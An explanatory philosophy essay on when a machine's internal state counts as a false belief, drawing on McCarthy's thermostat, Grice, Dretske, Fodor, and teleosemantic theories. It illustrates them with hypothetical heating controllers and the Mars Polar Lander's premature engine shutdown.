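# How machines can have false beliefs, and how to tell when one does

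## What it means for a machine's internal state to be false

A false belief represents things as being different from how they are. People often ascribe such beliefs to machines. They say that a satellite navigator "thinks" the car is on a parallel road, or that a printer "thinks" its tray is empty when it holds fifty sheets. Taken literally, this implies that the machine has an internal state that stands for some situation in the world, and that it can be in that state when the situation is different. Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence researchers have tried to work out when a physical state meets these conditions. A stone that has lain in the sun is still warm an hour after dark, but nobody says it is mistaken about the time of day. A theory of false belief in machines has to explain how the printer differs from the stone.

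### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considered a very simple case, a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and in between leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

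Formally, the ascription is a function B(s, p), which is true if the machine counts as believing the sentence p when it is in state s. The person ascribing the belief supplies the sentence, and McCarthy did not suppose that the thermostat contains anything like the words "too cold" or understands the concept. For a good ascription, he said, the beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change reasonably as observations come in, lead to actions that serve the goal, and be no more numerous than the behaviour calls for, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones.

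He admitted that he pressed the thermostat example partly as a provocation, since engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without the word "belief". His better reason was that ascribing beliefs helps people repair machines. A person can often correct a fault, he wrote, by diagnosing it as a false belief and then looking into the program only far enough to see how the machine represents that belief and what produced it. Suppose a shared computer will not run one user's program. The system may believe that he has just had his turn, or that he has used up his quota. A programmer can test these guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside.

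In another case, the upstairs of McCarthy's own house was too hot because a valve had stuck, and hot water kept flowing after a controller had signalled for it to stop. McCarthy considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, so the plumber had to replace a part rather than correct a belief. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it that way helps whoever has to fix it.

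The philosopher Aaron Sloman, who analysed minds as control systems, used more cautious terms, calling some states of a control system "belief-like" and others "desire-like". He distinguished them by the direction of causation between the state and the world. A belief-like state tends to change to match a feature of the environment when that feature changes. A desire-like state tends to set off actions that change the feature until it matches the state. In a thermostat, the temperature reading is belief-like and the dial setting is desire-like. Opening a window lowers the reading but doesn't move the dial, while turning up the dial makes the furnace warm the room. Both states may be just positions of pieces of metal, so what they are made of does not distinguish them.

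A belief-like state is an internal state that is set by incoming information and that the machine uses, together with its goals, to select actions. A wall thermometer has no such state because it doesn't select actions. The term leaves open whether the state is a belief in the full human sense, and most of what matters about error doesn't depend on the answer. The definition also distinguishes a false state from an unmet goal. If a thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the furnace needs to heat the room, but if the thermostat's reading is 20 °C in that same room, the reading is wrong.

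### Content, target, misrepresentation, malfunction

To say more exactly what is wrong with a reading takes four terms.

The *content* of a state is the condition it represents as holding, and the state is true if that condition holds. McCarthy ascribes to one state of the upstairs thermostat the content that the room is too cold, which is true if the room is at least a degree below the setting.

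The *target* is the particular thing or situation that the machine uses the state to describe at a given time. For the upstairs thermostat, the target is the upstairs of that house at that moment. If someone moves the thermostat to the cellar, the same state has the same content but a new target.

A machine's internal state *misrepresents* its target when its content is false of that target. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, takes an example from the instructions for an electric blanket. They warn the owner not to put the control on a radiator, where it will "think" that the whole room is hot and turn the blanket down, leaving the bed too cold. On a window sill in a cold draught, it will make the opposite mistake.

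A part *malfunctions*, as the stuck valve does, when it fails to do what someone designed it to do, or what selection or training shaped it to do.

Misrepresentation and malfunction can each occur without the other. Every part of the radiator control under the blanket works as the manufacturer intended, but the control registers the wrong room temperature. The thermostat with cut wires is part of a broken heating system but may still register the temperature correctly.

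An obvious objection to the blanket example is that the control's state may never have meant that the *room* is hot. It may have meant only that it is hot at the control, which is true on the radiator. In that case the device is badly placed but not mistaken. McCarthy's conditions do not clearly settle the matter, since both ascriptions are consistent, arise from observation and account for what the blanket does. He expected such ties to be rare, and compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless it is very short. But a device with three beliefs is like a very short cryptogram, so something other than economy and fit with behaviour has to decide what its states are about.

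### Signs that cannot be false

In one sense of "means", whatever a state means must be true. The philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave the examples "Those spots mean measles" and "The recent budget means that we shall have a hard year." Nobody can sensibly add that the patient doesn't have measles, or that the year will be an easy one. Smoke means fire in the same sense. If the smoke over a field turns out to come from a theatrical fog machine, we should conclude that it didn't mean fire, not that it meant fire falsely.

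Grice called this natural meaning, and he gave further tests for it. The spots mean measles, but it doesn't follow that anybody meant anything by them. The verb "mean" can't take a phrase in quotation marks here (the spots do not mean "he has measles"), and the claim can be restated as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles." Grice's contrasting example was the bell on a bus, where three rings mean that the bus is full. If the conductor miscounts and rings three times on a bus with empty seats, the rings still mean that the bus is full, even though that is false.

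A state that carries only natural meaning cannot misrepresent anything. If the curvature of a thermostat's metal strip means 21 °C only in the way that spots mean measles, then when a child has bent the strip by hand, its curvature does not mean 21 °C and so cannot be false.

Grice's other kind of meaning, the kind the bus bell has, does allow for falsehood, but he explained it through the intentions of someone trying to communicate something to an audience. No part of a thermostat has such intentions. Its designer had some, and one could try to derive the state's meaning from them, but that helps little with a state nobody designed, such as one a network acquired in training. A machine's false belief therefore needs a kind of meaning that can be false, like the bell's, but that requires no speaker, like the spots'.

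### The disjunction problem

The most natural attempt to supply such a meaning uses causes. A state means what causes it: the state that hot rooms bring about means that the room is hot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory, and he gave the name "disjunction problem" to the reason that it fails. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's work, sets the reason out with a cat called Graycat that somebody takes for a dog. Applied to the blanket control, with H as the name of its "hot" state, the argument takes three lines:

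1. A state means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Hot rooms reliably cause H, and so do hot radiators under the control.
3. Therefore H means "hot room or hot radiator", and H is true when a radiator causes it.

The same argument applies to causes other than radiators. Any proposed source of error can be added to the content as another alternative, which makes the state correct. As Cummins writes, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." For example, the mistake about Graycat becomes a correct thought that here is a dog-or-cat.

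Cummins gives two reasons why the wrong causes can also be reliable, even though people rarely put the control on a radiator and most cats do not look like dogs. First, if the circumstances of an error are described in enough detail (this cat, at dusk, from this angle), they will produce the same state every time. Second, some errors are systematic even without such a detailed description. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse has a state that shrews cause as reliably as mice do. Machines are, if anything, more prone to systematic error than people, because the same input to the same mechanism tends to give the same output, so a control on a radiator will be wrong every evening of the winter.

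The crude theory also can't count a miss as an error. Not every hot room causes H, since a control behind a thick curtain may stay cool. But if H means only what does cause it, then H means "hot room of the kind that trips this control", and the control has missed nothing. Cummins makes the corresponding point about cats that never cause anyone to think of a cat. With both adjustments to H's content, no false alarm or miss counts as an error.

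Mason Cash objects to the way philosophers usually set up the problem. In *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, he gives the example of a woman called Diedre, who has a state that is activated by kangaroos and, one day, by a wallaby. Cash argues that calling the state "kangaroo" already assumes what it ought to mean, whereas calling it "representation #7934" leaves the question open. If Diedre learned on kangaroos and walruses alone, the state may simply mean "an animal that moves by hopping on its back legs". That is true of the wallaby, so there is no need to give the state the strange content "kangaroo or wallaby". The warning is useful for machines because their states have whatever names their programmers gave them. A variable called `room_temp` need not have the temperature of the room as its content. But the warning removes only some of the supposed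 errors. A stuffed kangaroo in a museum does not hop, and if it activates #7934, then on the crude theory the content expands to include stuffed animals, just as it expanded to include wallabies.

The crude theory rules out McCarthy's hypothesis about the upstairs thermostat. Whatever put the device into its "too cold" state would be part of what the state meant, so the device could not be mistaken. Later causal theories try to keep the idea that causes determine meaning, but restrict which causes count. Fred Dretske counted only causes during a learning period, and Fodor required that the wrong causes be able to produce the state only because the right one can.

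### Four machines

The room for error in a machine's internal state depends a good deal on what lies between the world and that state. Four imaginary machines, ordered from simplest to most complex, illustrate the differences. The first three all have a target temperature of 20 °C.

Machine A is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as it warms. At 21 °C it opens a contact, which cuts the current to a heater, and when it cools to 19 °C it closes the contact again. It stores and infers nothing. Its curvature varies with one physical quantity, its own temperature, which is what *direct coupling* means.

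Machine B has a sensor in the bedroom and a controller in the hall. The sensor sends a reading by radio every five minutes, and the controller keeps the latest reading in memory and acts on it. Say the sensor's battery dies just after it sends a reading of 18. The controller keeps heating, and an hour later its memory still holds 18 while the bedroom is at 25.

Machine C predicts. It keeps an estimate of the temperature, works out what the next value should be given that the heater is on or off, and then moves this prediction part of the way towards what the sensor reports:

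new estimate = prediction + g × (reading − prediction)

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the reading gets. Suppose the old estimate is 19.0 and the heater normally adds half a degree in five minutes, so the prediction is 19.5. If the sensor reads 18.5 and g = 0.2, the new estimate is 19.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 19.3. If somebody has opened a window and the room is at 18.5, the sensor is right but the estimate is 0.8 of a degree too high.

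Machine D is a robot that carries parcels around a building. It stores a map of the rooms and the doors between them, along with a marker for its own position, and uses them to plan its routes. The map may be wrong because it shows a door that a builder has since bricked up. The marker could also be wrong even if the map is correct, for example by placing the robot in the kitchen when it is in the pantry.

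### The checks, in order

Testing whether one of these machines has a false belief takes six checks. The first is of the causal path, because if the state cannot be wrong, the other five are unnecessary.

1. Trace the causal path from the world to the state, and see whether it leaves room for error. Machine A is the hard case here.
2. Tell a mistaken machine from a broken one. This requires some account of what the parts are supposed to do, and functional theories of content make that the basis of meaning as well.
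3. Find out whether stored knowledge or inference has overridden the evidence, as the prediction of machine C outweighed a correct reading.
4. If the state has parts, as a map does, read its content from the relations among them.
5. Decide whether the structured state is false, and of what. The bricked-up door and the misplaced marker may send machine D into the same wall, but the first calls for a new map and the second for a new position on the old one.
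6. Check whether the machine can detect the error itself. Machine C at least computes a gap between prediction and reading, which gives it a sign that something is off; machine A computes nothing of the kind.

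## Checking whether the causal path from the world leaves room for error

Tracing a causal path means listing every link between a state and the thing someone takes it to describe, then checking whether each link could fail to pass on a change in the world and whether something else could trigger it. The thing at the far end of the path is *distal*, and whatever acts directly on the sensor is *proximal*. When a person hears a doorbell, the visitor is distal and the movement of air at the eardrum is proximal.

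For the first three machines, with the temperature of the room at the far end, the paths look like this:

| Machine | Links between the room and the state | How state and room can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| A | the strip's own temperature | a lamp warms the strip but not the room |
| B | sensor, radio message, stored number | the battery dies, or the room changes between messages |
| C | sensor, previous estimate, rule about the heater | somebody opens a window, which the rule ignores |

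Only the entry for machine A is disputed. A lamp beside the strip makes its curvature a bad indicator of the room's temperature, but the curvature still correctly indicates the strip's own temperature, and it isn't obvious that the strip's state was ever about anything else.

### Records that go out of date

Sloman distinguished machines like A from machines like B in *The Mind as a Control System* (1993). A thermostat registers temperature directly, but a computer may keep a summary of the state of its own memory, and the summary can go out of date. Suppose the summary shows which blocks of memory are free, so that the computer doesn't have to search them all whenever a program asks for space. If a program gives up block 40 and crashes before the summary changes, the summary still shows block 40 as occupied. The summary and the memory it describes are inside the same computer, so a causal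 path can leave room for error without reaching the outside world.

Sloman's contrast concerns errors that the machine can *detect*. The computer can check its summary against the memory and correct it, while the thermostat has nothing to compare its reading with. This is narrower than claiming that the computer's state can be false and the thermostat's cannot. A stopped clock in a locked room can show the wrong time even if nothing in the room could reveal the error. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga objects to philosophers who conflate the two claims. He argues that a system seems to need representations of its own representations to detect its mistakes, but that it is unclear why it should need them merely to have a false state. Sloman's contrast therefore leaves open whether machine A can be mistaken without any means of finding out.

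### Dretske's bacteria

Fred Dretske took up that question in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, using an organism about as simple as machine A. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope down towards the north, so bacteria that swim north along them also swim down, away from the surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet near the water, pointing the opposite way, can make the bacteria swim up into the oxygen and die.

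The magnet makes the state of the magnetosome false if that state means that oxygen-poor water lies in a certain direction, but the state is true if it means only that the magnetic field points in that direction, because near the bar magnet the field does point that way. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, quotes Dretske calling the lured bacterium "a plausible instance of misrepresentation" in one passage and saying in another that there is no reason to say that the organ is failing to do its job. These passages are best read as two stages of one argument, in which Dretske offered the bacterium as a promising case and then saw that he could not defend it. The bacterium needs oxygen-poor water, but a sensor that indicates only the direction of the field meets that need as long as nobody brings a magnet.

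A later finding complicates the textbook account of what the magnets in these bacteria are for. *Magnetic Misfits* (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, 2006) reports that a bacterium found in New England responds to high oxygen by swimming towards magnetic south, which in the Northern Hemisphere should take it up rather than down. If the textbook account is incomplete, so is the case for saying that the magnets represent oxygen-poor water. The claim that they represent the direction of the field is safe whether or not the account is complete, which is why it is so hard to rule out.

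### From one detector to learning

Dretske addressed this problem by asking what a system would need so that nobody could reinterpret its errors as correct reports of something nearer to it. In what follows, F is the distal condition, s₁, s₂ and so on are the stimuli at the sensors, and R is the internal state. The argument has three steps.

1. *One detector.* F produces s₁, and s₁ produces R. Whenever R occurs without F, s₁ has still occurred, so R can always be read as a correct report of s₁. This is the bacterium's situation.
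2. *Several fixed cues.* F produces s₁ or s₂, and either one produces R. Now R is not a reliable sign of s₁, since it often occurs without it. But it is a reliable sign of "s₁ or s₂", and on that reading it is again never false.
3. *Learning.* The system can pick up new cues for F and drop old ones. Last month s₁ or s₂ produced R, this month s₁, s₂ or s₃ does, and next month the list will be different. No list of stimuli gives R the same meaning throughout. Only F has stayed constant, so R means F, and it is false when one of the cues occurs without F.

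Dretske's argument from perceptual constancy only partly settles what an experience represents. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes the argument as his answer to why, on his earlier theory, a person who hears a doorbell isn't really hearing the membranes in the ear. A plate looks round from many angles although its image on the retina changes from one ellipse to another. The experience stays the same while the stimulation varies, so Dretske concludes that it must be tracking the plate. This rules out any single retinal image as the content, but not the long disjunction of all the images that a round plate can produce. Dretske's later paper added learning to deal with that disjunction.

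Machine A is clearly at the first step. Its strip responds directly only to its own temperature, and it still registers that temperature correctly when a lamp is beside it.

Machine B does no better, even though it has a memory. The 18 that its controller keeps after the battery dies also has a proximal reading, "the last message to arrive was 18," which stays true all night. Storage adds delay to the path without adding a second cue. If an engineer fits a spare sensor in the hall, for use when the bedroom sensor stops sending, B moves up to the second step, and the number 18 can be read as "the bedroom sensor last sent 18, or the hall sensor did." Anyone who can read the program can list all the alternatives.

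Machine C can reach each of its states in far more ways. Its estimate of 19.3 could also have come from a prediction of 19.0 and a reading of 20.5, since 19.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 19.3. Infinitely many pairs of a prediction p and a reading r give the same estimate, but they all satisfy one fixed equation, 0.8p + 0.2r = 19.3. For Dretske's purposes, a path can be very complicated and still be *closed*, so C does not get past the second step, even though it makes inferences and, on any ordinary view, can be badly wrong about the room.

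### Whether learning opens the list

Suppose we let machine C learn. It receives new inputs (the weather forecast, a light sensor, a switch on the window frame) and adjusts how much weight to give each. This should put it at the third step, but there are several difficulties.

The most familiar objection is that the stimuli a system *could* learn to use may form a fixed disjunction. Let L be the set of all these stimuli, which does not change over time. R can always be read as "some member of L that has by now become a cue has occurred," and on that reading R is never false either. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, concludes that appealing to learning and to a meaning that stays constant over time does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

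One can reply for Dretske that L is illegitimate because its members have nothing in common except that each might come to accompany F, so nobody can say what L contains without mentioning F. This reply has some force for an animal, which can learn to use almost any sight, sound or smell as a sign of food. It has much less force for a machine with twelve input channels, because whatever the machine learns will be some function of twelve numbers, and an engineer can specify the possible inputs without mentioning the temperature of the room. The list is open in Dretske's sense only if something keeps adding channels.

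Another difficulty is that the new version of C has to learn which inputs are worth using, and the simplest way is to check its predictions against its own thermometer. The light sensor then gains weight if it helps to predict the thermometer's next reading. C is therefore still predicting that reading, which is proximal, however the cues change. To track the room's temperature instead, it would need some correction that depends on the room. An occupant could provide this by pressing a button whenever the bedroom is cold, but even then C may only be learning to predict the button presses.

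Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, raises a related problem about a later version of Dretske's theory, on which an animal's state comes to represent what it indicates because conditioning connects it to a useful action. Stich's example is a rat in a training box. When the experimenter closes one switch, a light goes on and a second switch closes, which connects a bar to the food dispenser. The rat learns to press the bar when it sees the light. The state that controls the pressing now correlates with the light being on, with each switch being closed, and with the fact that pressing the bar will produce food. Dretske would have to say which of these the state has the function of indicating, and Stich finds nothing in the theory that settles this. Learning may explain why the state represents something beyond the rat's retina, but the state could still represent any of several things along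 the causal path.

The meaning of an internal state may also depend on where the learner has lived. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroys look like monarchs but lack the noxious substance. Stich imagines a species of bird that cannot tell them apart, living in a region where viceroys are common at one end and absent at the other. He supposes that a bird at the viceroy-free end learns to recognise monarchs, while a bird at the other end learns to recognise "monarch or viceroy". Because viceroys thin out gradually between the two ends, there is no principled place to say that the meaning changes. So when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, there is no principled way to say whether it has made a mistake.

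This also bears on Dretske's older idea of a learning period. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a survey of such theories, notes that misrepresentation is impossible during this period. If what the learner encounters in that time fixes the content, the content can be no more definite than the learner's surroundings were. A heating controller trained in a house where a lamp occasionally warmed the sensor is in the same position as the bird in the middle of the state.

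### Directness depends on the content

All these arguments assume that a sceptic can always retreat safely to the proximal reading. That retreat has a drawback, which a speedometer illustrates. De Sá Pereira describes Dretske's example of a simple device that represents a car's speed by registering the rotation of its axle. With wheels 2.0 metres around, ten turns a second is 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, and the maker marks the dial accordingly. If the car is then fitted with wheels 2.2 metres around, ten turns a second is about 79 kilometres an hour, but the needle still points to 72. The device has registered the axle's rotation correctly but shows the wrong speed for the car. Dretske held that the device represents the car's speed because somebody designed it to, and that its use of the axle is just a fact about how it does so.

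The needle's path is direct if the content concerns the axle and indirect if it concerns the car. Machine A's strip is likewise coupled directly to its own temperature but linked to the room's temperature only indirectly, through the air, the casing and anything warm nearby. "Direct" and "indirect" therefore describe the relation between a state and one proposed content. Because the same state is related directly to one content and indirectly to another, the distinction does not sort machines into those that can be mistaken and those that cannot.

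The proximal reading can also leave room for error. If a child bends the strip with a finger, its curvature is wrong even about the strip's own temperature. A sceptic can retreat again and say that the curvature means only that the strip has this shape, which is never false. But then the curvature represents nothing except itself, and it no longer helps explain why the heater went off.

Artiga uses this point to defend very simple detectors as genuine representations. His main example is how crickets escape from bats, which hunt by ultrasound. About a quarter of a cricket's 60 or 70 auditory receptors respond best to high frequencies. These receptors pass the signal to a nerve cell called AN2, whose firing makes the cricket steer away. The path is short, and most of it is probably innate, but it still leaves room for error. If AN2's firing represents bats, it is false whenever no bat is nearby.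 If it represents only ultrasound, it is still false when an experimenter triggers it with an electrode. Artiga also describes an error that occurs naturally in fire ants. The chemicals that make them carry away a corpse are present in living ants too, along with others that block the response. An ant that fails to produce the blocking chemicals gets carried out of the nest alive.

The philosopher Tyler Burge would say that the cricket and the ant merely register information. De Sá Pereira, who partly agrees with him, explains that Burge thinks representation requires perceptual constancy, the ability to track the same thing in the world through very different sensory stimulation. Burge accepts that anyone can assign truth conditions to a simpler state, but he thinks doing so explains nothing beyond what the state's sensitivity and biological role already explain.

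Artiga replies with the example of pheromone traps. A male moth flies into a trap baited with a female's scent, and Artiga thinks that a full explanation has to mention the absent female. What is present does fully explain machine A's behaviour, however. The lamp warmed the strip, the strip bent, the contact opened and the heater went off. Saying that the strip was wrong about the room adds that a patch of sunlight or a hot pipe would have had the same result, and that moving the device would fix the problem. That is useful to whoever has to fix it, which was McCarthy's reason for talking of a thermostat's beliefs, but the gain is modest. Artiga seems right that simple detectors can misrepresent, but Burge also seems right that we learn little about the simplest ones by saying so.

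A theory of content can also leave room for error without requiring complexity. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider the view that a belief N has the content p if and only if the two are positively correlated, meaning that P(p | N) is greater than P(p). Imagine a hundred evenings with McCarthy's electric blanket. The room is hot on 20 of them, and on another 5 the room is cool but the control sits on a hot radiator. The control goes into its "hot" state on 18 of the hot evenings and all 5 of the radiator evenings. The chance of a hot room is 0.20 overall, but 18/23, or about 0.78, given the "hot" state. On this view, the state means that the room is hot, even though it is false on the five radiator evenings.

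But the same calculation also supports the content "hot room or hot radiator", which has a probability of 0.25 overall and 1.00 given the "hot" state. Correlation therefore leaves room for error, but it doesn't settle whether the state has the narrower content "hot room", which would make it false when only the radiator is hot. Sober and colleagues look for circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief with the narrower content. A blanket control didn't evolve, so its designer would have to choose the content.

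### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor hoped to choose between contents without appealing to learning or design. Slater contrasts Dretske's genetic account, which looks at how a state came to carry information, with Fodor's, which looks at causal relations that hold at one time. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. On a dark night, a cow may cause somebody to think "horse". If horses didn't cause that thought, cows wouldn't either, since a cow causes it only by looking like a horse. But if cows stopped causing it, horses still would. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought means *horse* rather than *horse or cow*.

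We can test this on the blanket control by breaking each link in turn. If we insulate the base, radiators no longer produce the "hot" state, but hot rooms still do. If we remove the insulation and seal the air vents instead, hot rooms no longer produce the state, or do so only very slowly, but a radiator under the base still does. Neither link depends on the other, so the test gives no reason to treat radiators as the error. Both links do depend on a third, from the temperature of the part inside the control to its "hot" state. If we cut that link, neither hot rooms nor radiators produce the state, but it survives the loss of either of the others. By Fodor's rule, then, the state means that the *part* is hot, which is the proximal stimulus again. For human thoughts, Fodor replied, much as Dretske had, that the stimuli through which people recognise horses are too varied and open-ended for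 any proximal condition to be what a thought about horses means, but the control has no such variety of stimuli.

Radiators arguably affect the control only because the manufacturer wanted it to respond to hot rooms and would not have built it otherwise. That dependence is asymmetric, but it rests on history and purpose, which Fodor wanted his theory to do without. The theory's main difficulty is explaining what makes the dependence asymmetric. With cows and horses, the obvious explanation is that people mistake cows for horses, but this assumes that the thought already means *horse*. Unless something other than meaning explains the asymmetry, the theory describes a pattern found in meaningful states without explaining how a state comes to have a meaning.

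### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An indirect causal path from the world is not enough to make a state capable of being false. *Representation Re-construed*, a paper on how scientists ascribe representations, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's objection that if being reliably caused by something were enough to represent it, the firing pin of a gun would represent whether the trigger is pressed, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Adding more links or delay to the causal path would not make these states capable of error. Rust is already a kind of stored record, since it stays on a gate long after the rain has dried, but rust on a gate during a drought is not a false representation of the weather.

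An indirect path isn't strictly necessary for error either. The child's finger can make the strip wrong even about the quantity it is directly coupled to, if that quantity is what the strip's state represents. Error requires only that the state can occur when its content is false. This is rare with direct coupling and common with indirect links, which is why Sloman and Dretske looked for error there. But whether it can happen depends on the content as well as the path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, whose truth depends both on the weather and on its being that belief rather than the belief that today is rainy.

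Tracing the path therefore gives a list of candidate contents, roughly one for each link, and the circumstances in which each would be false. Machine A's list is short and its errors are few, but a spacecraft's list can be long enough for a fatal error to go unnoticed.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and sent no signal after it entered the atmosphere. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, published its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* in March 2000. The board had no data from the descent, but it concluded from tests on the ground that the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down about 40 metres above the surface.

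The engines had to stop as soon as the lander touched down, so its computer needed to detect contact with the ground. It could do so only indirectly, through a magnetic sensor on each of the three legs that responded when the leg moved relative to the body, as it would when a foot met the surface. The software sampled the sensors a hundred times a second and recorded a touchdown if one of them gave two touchdown readings in a row. Below 40 metres, it was to shut off the engines if a touchdown was on record. The causal path runs from the ground to the foot, the leg, the sensor, the pair of readings, the stored record and the engine command.

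The legs also moved when they unfolded, at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. Tests showed that the jolt usually tripped the sensors long enough to produce two readings in a row. The board thought it almost certain that this had happened on at least one leg. The software should have ignored anything that happened so early, but it kept the record. When it checked that record at 40 metres, a touchdown was already recorded. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres a second. Without its engines, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the intended 2.4.

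This failure required two weak links together. The movement of a leg stood in for contact with the ground, as the axle did for the speed of the car, and the record of that movement outlasted it, like the 18 in machine B's memory. If the false signal had ended with the jolt, it would have been gone long before 40 metres, and a lasting record of genuine contact would have done no harm.

At the moment when the engines stopped, the stored record could be read in at least three ways:

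- "A leg sensor has at some time given two touchdown readings in a row." This was true.
- "A leg sensor is giving touchdown readings now." This was almost certainly false, since the jolt had long passed.
- "The lander is on the ground." This was false by 40 metres.

By Dretske's argument, nobody can exclude the first reading, on which the computer was never mistaken, because the lander had only one kind of cue and learned nothing during the descent. But a record that some sensor once tripped is no reason to shut off an engine in mid-air. The command to shut it off makes sense only if the record means that the lander has landed, which is what the engineers designed the record to indicate.

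## Telling a mistaken machine from a broken one

The Mars lander's stored record counts as false because engineers designed it to indicate a landing. People also judge whether a machine is broken by what it was designed to do, yet the lander's leg sensors were working normally. Replacing a sensor would fix a malfunction but may not correct a false state.

### Faults without false states

Machine B's false state is the old 18 in its controller, which works perfectly. The dead bedroom sensor produces no readings, so it has no false ones. Suppose the maker reprograms the controller to delete any reading more than ten minutes old. Ten minutes after the battery dies, the controller has no bedroom temperature on record, so the same fault now leads to missing information instead of a false state.

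A machine with no faults can also be wrong in unusual conditions. For example, a street lamp with a light sensor on top switches its internal state to "dark" and comes on when little light reaches the sensor. In all four cases in the table, the state is "dark".

| | The state is true | The state is false |
|---|---|---|
| Parts sound | Night has fallen | It is noon, and a pigeon is sitting on the sensor |
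| Parts faulty | The sensor has jammed, and it happens to be midnight | The sensor has jammed, and it is noon |

When the sensor is jammed at midnight, the lamp's state is true by luck. Nobody looking at the street could tell this lamp from a working one, since both are on, as they should be. At sunrise the working lamp goes off and the jammed one stays on. A change in conditions also distinguishes the two false states. If someone chases the pigeon away, the lamp's state becomes true again, but the jam needs a repair.

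Sorting cases into this table requires a view about what the parts are supposed to do, for the rows, and about what "dark" means, for the columns. Functional theories of content, also known as teleosemantics, try to derive the meaning from the parts' function.

### From function to content

Dretske called the result *functional meaning*. Consider a fuel gauge whose needle has stuck at "empty" in a car with a full tank. In Grice's natural sense, the needle's position no longer means anything about the fuel, because the fuel no longer affects it. But the gauge's function is still to indicate how much fuel is left, and pointing to "empty" is how it is supposed to indicate an empty tank. The needle's position therefore has the functional meaning that the tank is empty, which is false. In general, a part can keep its function while failing to perform it, which is how its states can have false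 meanings. This leaves open whether the function concerns the distal condition or the proximal one, a question Dretske's argument from learning was meant to settle.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looked instead at how a system uses the state. She distinguished the *producer*, which makes the state, from the *consumer*, which acts on it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, sets out a version of this idea in four terms:

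- R is the state.
- B is the behaviour with which the consumer responds to R.
- E is the end that the consumer has the function of achieving.
- C is the condition in which B will bring about E.

R then represents C. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which protects them if an eagle is overhead. The call therefore means that there is an eagle, even if monkeys also give it for clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

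This rule gives an answer about McCarthy's electric blanket, where correlation and Fodor's asymmetric dependence did not. The consumer of the "hot" state is the part that reduces the current, and its purpose is to keep the sleeper comfortably warm. Reducing the current does this when the room is warm, but not when only the control is, so the state means that the room is warm. If the control is on a radiator in a cold room, the "hot" state is false.

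Under Papineau's rule, a state can also mean something other than what its label says. Suppose the programmer of the street lamp had called its state `is_night`. The lamp's purpose is to let people see where they are going, and switching it on serves that purpose whenever the street is dark. On Papineau's rule, then, the state means that the street is dark, which is true during an eclipse at noon, even though the label would make the state seem false.

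A state can be false most of the time without losing its content. Suppose that clouds cause most of a monkey's eagle calls and eagles cause only 2 in every 100. Suppose also that glancing up takes 1 unit of effort, and that an unseen eagle does harm equal to 1,000 units. Responding to all 100 calls then takes 100 units of effort and prevents 2,000 units of harm. If a state's content were its usual cause, the call would mean "cloud". Papineau replies that a function is an effect that brought some advantage, and that glancing up at clouds brought none. He compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

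Papineau also considers a thirsty monkey that sets off towards a dried-up stream and, by luck, finds a pool halfway there. The monkey satisfies its thirst, but its belief was false and did not perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. In the case of the jammed lamp at midnight, the state is true although the part that produced it has failed. So neither a good outcome nor a true state shows that the mechanism is working.

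### The frog and the pellet

A standard test case for functional theories is the frog, whose eye Jerome Lettvin and colleagues studied in the 1950s. A frog flicks out its tongue at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter tosses past it. Nothing is wrong with the frog's eyes or brain, so flicking at a pellet is not a malfunction. It is a mistake if the state behind the tongue-flick means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Evolutionary history doesn't seem to settle which it means, because enough of the small dark things that flew past frogs' ancestors were flies that a mechanism for catching such things also caught flies.

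Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two difficulties in such cases, using the example of the dragonfly, which catches about 95% of the prey it pursues. The difficulty he calls horizontal is choosing between points along the causal path, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on the dragonfly's retina. Millikan's appeal to consumers deals with this, since the motor system needs a mosquito, not just a pattern of light, to succeed. The vertical difficulty is choosing between properties of the mosquito, such as being a mosquito, being nutritious and being small enough to catch. All of these help explain why catching it benefits the dragonfly, so the appeal to consumers doesn't choose between them.

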